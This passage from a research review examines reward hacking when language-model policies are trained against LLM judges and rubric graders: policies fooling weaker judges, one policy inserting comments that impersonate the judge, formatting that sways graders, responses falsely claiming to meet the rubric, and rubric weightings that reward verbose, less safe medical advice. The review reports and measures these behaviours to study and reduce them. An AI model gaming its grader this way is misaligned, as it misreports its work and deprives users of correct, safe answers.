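AUC is a better guide, since judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings). The 95% interval is −0.94 to −0.14, which is too narrow because the same judges and policies recur in several pairings. Ranking by AUC also gave the right order for three judges that Wang had held back for a blind test, though a random ordering would be right one time in six.

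The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions, not strings of strange symbols. An LLM agent classified 220 of them and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. With every judge except the Qwen3 one, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so the policies did not get wrong answers accepted by writing more.

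### What happened to accuracy

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, both policies ended with about the accuracy they had started with. Accuracy fell with weaker judges. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and by then the judge accepted practically every answer. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy was therefore 0.98. Zhou uses starting accuracy to predict the largest possible gap, which would be 0.67 for this policy, but that method works only if training doesn't make the policy worse.

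When the reward came from the correct answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). That control had only two runs for each policy.

Accuracy measured during training can overstate progress. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the policy's training answers became more accurate early on, with one average rising from 23% to 47%. These answers were random samples, while the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Wang checked four of the improving pairings at step 50. In one, the accuracy of random samples on test problems had risen by 23 points, but greedy accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers that greedy decoding already produced. Training on the correct answers had the same early effect.

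Agnihotri and Kapoor got a better result from a reference-free judge. Their policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. On training problems, a run with random rewards fell 2 to 5 points behind, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. The share of problems the policy solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 85.2% to 88.4%, which they take as a sign that it learned to solve new problems instead of just becoming more consistent. This is weak evidence, because Wang found increases of 10 and 20 points in the same measure where greedy accuracy had not detectably changed. The gain in accuracy still shows that a judge without the answer key can provide useful training. Their policy started with far fewer wrong answers for a judge to accept than Zhou's did.

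### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge. Some point to the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, and others to the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. If the second explanation is right, even a good judge would become easy to fool once the policy surpassed it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge without access to the correct answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3%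 for a policy rewarded using the correct answers. The judge-trained policy's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, a pattern that Gao and colleagues described but Zhou and Wang did not find.

The policy had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent in the debate. These comments appeared in about 90% of responses when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

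Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then hacked the judge faster. The judge's lower skill and the wider gap between judge and policy could explain this equally well, because the policy was the same in both experiments and weakening the judge changed both.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap more generally through games between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. Each model has one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap in general ability if both ratings rise equally fast with that ability, and only on the overseer's ability if the adversary's rating stays flat.

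In their debate game, which used factual questions, the judge's rating rose with ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, which supports the explanation based on the judge's skill. When one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it, the adversary's rating rose faster than the overseer's, mainly because more capable models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. The players were prompted, not trained against a particular overseer, so the games offer only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

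Wang designed his pairings to separate the two explanations. He measured the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. A larger gap means a judge further ahead of the policy, which should be harder to fool if the gap sets the pace. Before running the second stage of the study, Wang chose two comparisons in which the larger gap belonged to the weaker judge. All the judges in them are Qwen2.5 models.

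| Comparison | Judge | Policy | Gap | Steps until h reached 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly, contrary to the gap explanation.

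The full set of 12 pairings can't settle the question. For any one policy, Wang's gap is the judge's AUC on another scale, minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two measures, and he had two policies. Over all the pairings, the number of steps until h reached 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91.

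Wang's experiments also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues. His only judge smaller than the policy, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved nearly as many of the test problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). The policy fooled it no sooner than it fooled the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Both plateaus were close to 1, which left almost no room for a difference in how thoroughly the policy fooled them. The Qwen3 judge was also much easier to fool than a Llama judge with nearly the same AUC, so AUC alone doesn't determine how easily a judge is fooled.

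The evidence so far favours the judge's skill as the explanation when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. A better test would include more policies of different abilities, and judges that are clearly weaker than the policy but from the same model family.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against judges that could see the correct answer but sometimes accepted empty responses, such as a lone bracket. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of response by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited a flaw, the flaw it exploited first had the highest product. The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor. A flaw in the judge only affects training if the policy produces responses that trigger it, which depends on the policy's habits as well as its ability.

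### Factual questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. At its normal threshold, a Qwen judge working without reference answers accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so guessing earned more reward on average than abstaining. The Llama model learned to answer every question and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with rewards based on the answer key.

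Making the judge stricter led the policy to refuse questions it could answer. Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was now 0.98. It rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

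Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges had similar doubts about former states. Adding judges also helped little in Zhou's experiments when the judges made the same errors.

Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't always prevent reward hacking. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case from 16 training runs with different models and rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each response with the correct answer. Around step 400, the share of responses GPT-4o judged correct began to climb from about 30%, eventually reaching 95%. The share also rose from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su had not used for training.

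The answers showed no sign of improvement. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Searching for the reference answer is a rough check. GPT-4o's errors were consistent, since five repeat gradings gave scores between 32% and 34%. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.

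The policy had started using headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". To test whether formatting had swayed the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar structure to the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. Their score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that the judge favours structured responses, but GPT-4o could have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer.

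Su then replaced the long grading prompt with five lines asking whether the predicted answer matched the correct one, and has not seen the problem since. This is only weak evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem, because 15 of the original 16 runs showed no such jump either. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to fool it would score highly in both.

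## When the rubric grader credits criteria that were not met

When there is no answer key, a rubric splits grading into smaller questions, one for each criterion. Graders still get some of these wrong, and a policy can learn to get credit for criteria its responses don't meet.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a good response should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the reward as

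reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights added together)

The reward runs from 0 to 1. All the weights in their data were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses a different formula, which subtracts penalties from the weights earned and divides by the positive weights only. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4. An empty response avoids the penalty and earns 4/14, or 0.29, under the first formula but 0 under HealthBench's. A response that meets all three positive criteria but incurs the penalty earns 10/14, or 0.71, under the first formula and 6/10, or 0.60, under HealthBench's.

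Here is an invented rubric for a question about chest pain:

- Weight 5: tells the reader to call an ambulance and not to drive to hospital.
- Weight 3: lists other warning signs.
- Weight 2: uses plain language.

Response A tells the reader to call an ambulance but doesn't mention driving, so it misses the first criterion. It meets the other two. The training grader credits all three, for a reward of 10/10, or 1.0. A stronger panel doesn't credit the first, which leaves 5/10, or 0.5.

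GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so this one mistake also affects the other responses in the group.

| Response | Weights of criteria met | Correct reward | Reward from the training grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 5, 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 5, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

With correct rewards, training would make B and C more likely and A and D less likely. With the grader's mistake, training reinforces A most strongly. C's reward falls below the average, so C becomes less likely, even though it gives the full safety advice and A doesn't.

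### Counting false credit

A rising training reward can reflect both real improvement and false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and examined the newly credited criteria, which the training grader credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted the credit as incorrect if all three members of their panel rejected it.

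exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training grader in the chest-pain example had previously credited only the plain-language criterion, its new credits would have a total weight of 8. The panel rejects credits with a combined weight of 5, so the exploitation rate would be 5/8, or 62.5%.

If the panel members disagree, the credit counts as correct. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

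The rate includes some regained credits that are the grader's ordinary mistakes, not errors the policy has learned to exploit. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so a criterion can lose credit and regain it by chance. A change in the rate over a run is therefore more informative than its level at any one point.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and another used gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold grader. All four runs used the same training settings, with 16 responses per prompt and five passes through the data.

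The researchers chose these two graders after testing several models on responses from the untrained policy. The table gives each grader's agreement with the majority of the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and the share of all criteria that it credited but the panel rejected.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine (%) | Wrongly credited, medicine (%) | Agreement, science (%) | Wrongly credited, science (%) |
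|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

Across model families, a grader's size was a poor guide to how often it wrongly credited criteria. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model did almost as well as the 120-billion-parameter one, while a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrongly credited almost a third of the science criteria and more than a third of the medical ones.

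The 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini in medicine is a share of all criteria, and the untrained policy met only about a quarter to 30% of them by weight. If the error rates did not depend on the weights, roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits were already wrong before training. The same calculation for science gives a little over 40%.

Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, the stronger grader, the rate was much lower and showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

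The rise under the weak grader may have occurred because the policy got better at producing responses that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits, or because it ran out of criteria it could easily learn to meet, so false credits made up a larger share of the new ones. Either way, most of the newly earned reward eventually came from criteria that the whole panel judged unmet.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows these scores alongside the panel's gold rewards for the two policies trained with GPT-4o-mini.

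| Step | Panel: medicine, weak grader | Panel: science, weak grader | HealthBench: weak grader | HealthBench: strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their listed scores is 19%. With the strong grader, the score rose until step 350, then stayed nearly level. HealthBench uses different rubrics and a different grader from the training runs, so the decline is not limited to the panel's scores. However, the decline is small, and each configuration has only one training run.

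At step 450, the medical policy trained with the weak grader still scored well above the untrained model, both on HealthBench and with the panel. A better grader doesn't guarantee better responses, since judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's responses to those of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b.

Larger policies also exploited the grader. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, using Qwen2.5 policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned higher gold rewards than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400, the end of the run, for the largest. In the story experiments of Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, the largest policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked earliest.

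### Whether the panel is right

The exploitation rate depends on the panel's verdicts, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. GPT-4o-mini scored a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 and 80.1, close to the panel members' scores.

This result supports the ranking of the two training graders. It gives less reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when they disagree, because neither matched the experts clearly better. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may therefore have been correct. Requiring the panel to be unanimous doesn't remove this doubt, because its unanimous rejections matched the experts' verdicts with scores of 80.5 and 80.3, no better than its members did individually. The members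 can still share mistakes, so the evidence doesn't justify calling the exploitation rate a lower bound on what human graders would find. The experts also marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked this independently in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* People labelled whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met 2,458 criteria, and 18 language models then judged the same cases. The researchers scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so random guessing scores 50.

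On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 and gpt-oss-120b scored 88.9. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and gpt-oss-120b scored 77.1. The panel's advantage over a strong training grader may therefore be small for written answers and much larger for long agent tasks.

Peng and colleagues also found that strong graders tend to make different mistakes. Among GPT-5.4 and later versions of the panel's Gemini and Claude models, errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. This makes it less likely that all three panel members would wrongly reject the same criterion. One of the two main types of error was adding a requirement the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. If only one panel member does this, the unanimity rule prevents the mistake from raising the exploitation rate.

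### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training grader's explanation and the panel's explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training grader had made the error. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups. The examples below are invented, although the pregnancy criterion is adapted from one of the medical rubrics.

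| Mistake | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | Tells the reader to call an ambulance and not to drive | Tells the reader only to call an ambulance | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as stated | States that the pain could be a heart attack | Urges the reader to call an ambulance but never mentions the heart | 34.6% |
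| Matching too loosely | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that the blood changes during pregnancy | 29.4% |

In most of the compound cases, the grader found one required element and overlooked another. These made up 32.9% of all incorrect credits, while failures to count a required number of items made up about 3%. The second group also includes credit for recommendations that lacked a required reason, which made up 16.6% of all cases. The largest part of the third group was credit for covering the general topic without making the specific claim, which made up 21.1% of all cases.

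The first two groups are hard to separate, since a criterion that requires a recommendation and a reason could reasonably count as compound. The exact shares therefore matter less than the common pattern, which is that the grader finds relevant text without checking that everything required is there.

Clearer instructions may not solve this. The grading prompt already said to credit a criterion only if the response met all of it, with an exception for lists of examples. Peng and colleagues tested a stricter prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. It raised the balanced accuracy of gpt-oss-120b by 8.5 points on coding records but lowered it by 2.6 on research reports. Their benchmark also excludes criteria that combine several independent conditions, so its scores may overstate how well graders handle rubrics like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, where compound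 criteria were the largest source of false credit.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the two graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes. That mix also hardly changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are basic weaknesses of rubric grading rather than of one model. Their method may have made the mistakes look more alike than they were. They prompted GPT-5.4 to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which could hide differences between graders or between early and late training.

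### Credit that survives deletion

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a grader's credit depends on the response containing the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader credits the criterion anyway.

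In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in another. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro regraded the policies on separate prompts. In both runs the training reward rose while the panel's score fell.

For the deletion test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses from training that had received credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response. In one, it removed all the content needed to meet the criterion but kept the general statements. In the other, a control, it removed general statements but kept the required content. The training graders then marked the edited versions.

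| Grader | Credits kept after deleting required content | Credits kept after deleting general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the graders had relied on the required content, few credits in the first column would have remained after it was deleted. GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 11 percentage points more of its credits after this deletion than after the control edit. For GPT-5.4-mini the difference was 25 points, but it still kept more than two thirds of its credits.

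The edited responses stay on topic but lack the necessary part, so these figures come from unusually hard cases and are not error rates for ordinary responses. Some of the original credits may already have been false, and deletion couldn't reveal those errors. GPT-5.5 may also have failed to delete some of the required content. Responses that nearly meet a criterion are still a risk in training, because a policy that learns to write them can get most of the reward without doing the specific thing the criterion requires.

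As part of a larger training method, Fan and Yoon had the grader give each criterion three scores: whether the response fulfils it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score sets the credit, so a response that lacks the required content should get no credit even if its fulfilment score is high. Removing these evidence checks from the full method lowered scores by 1.22 points on a difficult part of HealthBench and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. Each result comes from a single training run. The same model also gives all three scores, so the method still relies on the grader detecting missing content.

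### Responses that claim to meet the rubric

A grader can also give credit because a response includes a claim that it is complete. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this when they compared two ways of preparing a policy for rubric-based reinforcement learning on science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitated whole answers written by a larger model. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Only the larger model had access to the rubric. Qwen3-32B then graded both policies during reinforcement learning.

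Responses from the policy prepared by supervised fine-tuning increasingly included claims that the answer was correct, complete or in line with the rubric, even when they left out the requested explanation or derivation. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses, compared with 1.7% for the distilled policy.

Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged responses again. This time they told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. They kept the original scores for all other responses.

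| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The new instructions alone brought the first score down to 0.422, and checking the quotations accounted for little of the fall. Qwen3-32B could therefore recognise many of the empty claims once its prompt warned about them. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues changed their gold grader's instructions, it continued to accept invented usage policies.

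The small change for the distilled policy is weaker evidence. Because the researchers regraded only 1.7% of its responses, its average could not have fallen by more than 0.017. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to 500 held-out science questions under similar instructions. The 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.829 after distillation and reinforcement learning. Those scores may come from different checkpoints, and GPT-4o-mini was the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Still, they suggest the gap between the two methods can be much smaller than the regrading implies.

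False credit also weakened the training signal. By step 600 of the run that began with supervised fine-tuning, the rubric grader gave full marks to all eight responses in a group for 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric reward gave GRPO no basis for favouring one response over another, even if only some contained a real answer.

The policy may have learned to claim success during supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had instructed the larger model to maximise the rubric score when it wrote the training answers, so those answers may have included such claims. Reinforcement learning would then have made the claims more common because the grader rewarded them. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy tends to exploit the flaw it already triggers most often.

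Removing that instruction didn't prevent false credit. In another run, the larger model could write complete answers without trying to maximise its score, but the policy later learned to list what an answer should include instead of providing it. By step 896, a rule for detecting such lists flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but the grader had given full marks to some outlines with no answer.

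## When the rubric leaves out what matters

A policy can raise its rubric reward while its responses get worse, even if the grader makes no mistakes. For example, a response could meet all three criteria of the invented chest-pain rubric and still recommend a dangerous drug dose, or put the advice to call an ambulance after a page of background. A perfect grader would give it the full reward, because no criterion covers either fault.

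### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in their medical run graded by gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two training graders. Their panel of three stronger models compared the final policy's responses with the untrained model's, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the same three models judged both times, a difference in grading ability can't explain the reversal.

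In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several aspects of quality. The last column shows the results when the test was repeated on HealthBench conversations.

| Aspect | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
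| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A better training grader reduced the drop in overall score but did not eliminate it. In the medical runs, the score fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. These figures appear to come from only one panel member, GPT-5.4, which would explain why the medical drop with gpt-oss-120b is 0.95 and not 1.02.

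The judges without a rubric had instructions that favoured short, accurate responses. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but the 78.4% partly reflects it.

The choice of judge matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B policies trained with rubric rewards in four subjects. Two judge models then compared each policy's responses with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. The table gives the untrained model's share of the wins, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

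| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently weighted completeness above brevity while GPT-5.6-luna did not. The medical result is better supported, because both judges and all three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained model. On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't always make responses worse.

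### Rewarding what is present

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the medical policy got worse because its rubrics mostly reward a response for what it includes. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that was for specific factual statements, and the rest was for lists, style, safety disclaimers and mentions of a topic. Criteria that check for the absence of a fault, such as a medical error or an invented requirement, carried 8.6%.

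This imbalance is hard to avoid because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead, go off topic or overstate its case.

Over the run, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The gain on presence criteria added about 13 points to a reward out of 100. If the policy had started failing every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

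Meanwhile, average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To test whether this growth was related to the rubric gains, the researchers compared each prompt's responses at different checkpoints with that prompt's own average, which kept differences in prompt difficulty from distorting the result. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had almost no correlation with length or the number of claims.

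The correlation between presence criteria and the share of wrong claims was also close to zero. The longer responses therefore seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable. A patient reading one would still see more false statements.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by training a policy on rubrics with more absence criteria. The HealthBench repeat can't replace that test, because it used the same policy, trained on the original rubrics, and the judges who scored overall quality saw no rubric. HealthBench gives absence criteria 22.5% of the weight and the overall decline was smaller, but that may reflect the different prompts, on which response length grew by 1.7 times instead of 2.8.

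### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Even when a rubric includes what matters most, adding up the criteria can also favour a response that misses it. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion worth 4 points and six easy ones worth 1 point each, and the score is the share of points earned. A response that meets the critical criterion and one easy one scores 0.5, while a response that meets only the six easy ones scores 0.6. Training then favours the second response, even though the grader judged every criterion correctly.

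*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect in medicine with two scores, both judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set of criteria. After training with a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

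In one test case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers also tested the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning raised the reward by 1.1. A policy could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more relevant item and still get a higher reward. However, the grader may have given some of the credit for naming an item in error, so the experiment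 doesn't fully separate compensation from grading errors.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed or penalised less useful ones, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Extra weight would help in the invented rubric, where giving the critical criterion 12 points would raise the first response's score to 0.72, against 0.33 for the second. GRPO may be part of the reason it didn't help in training, because only score differences within a group have an effect. If all eight responses miss the critical criterion, their scores can differ only on the easy ones, however much weight the critical one has.

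### Grouping the criteria

The fix proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it:

reward = (weights of groups fully met) / (weights of all groups)

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. In the invented rubric, suppose the critical criterion and two easy ones form one group, with weight 6, and the other four criteria form a second, with weight 4.

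| Response meets | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| The critical criterion and one easy one | 0.5 | 0 |
| The critical criterion and both easy ones in its group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All six easy criteria but not the critical one | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Grouping separates the last two responses, which the weighted sum scores equally. It also gives no credit to the first response, which got the critical decision right.

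With grouping, the value of meeting a criterion depends on the rest of its group. Suppose a policy meets the critical criterion 5% of the time and each easy one 90% of the time, independently. Raising the policy's success rate on an easy criterion in the first group by 10 percentage points would add 0.01 to the average reward under the weighted sum, but less than 0.003 with grouping. The same increase on the critical criterion would add 0.04 under the weighted sum and about 0.049 with grouping.

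ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group of criteria. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned 32 criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it includes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes these groups once for each prompt, before training.

The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the reward, using the same prompts and averaging three runs for each version.

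| Medical policy, 4 billion parameters | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
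| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

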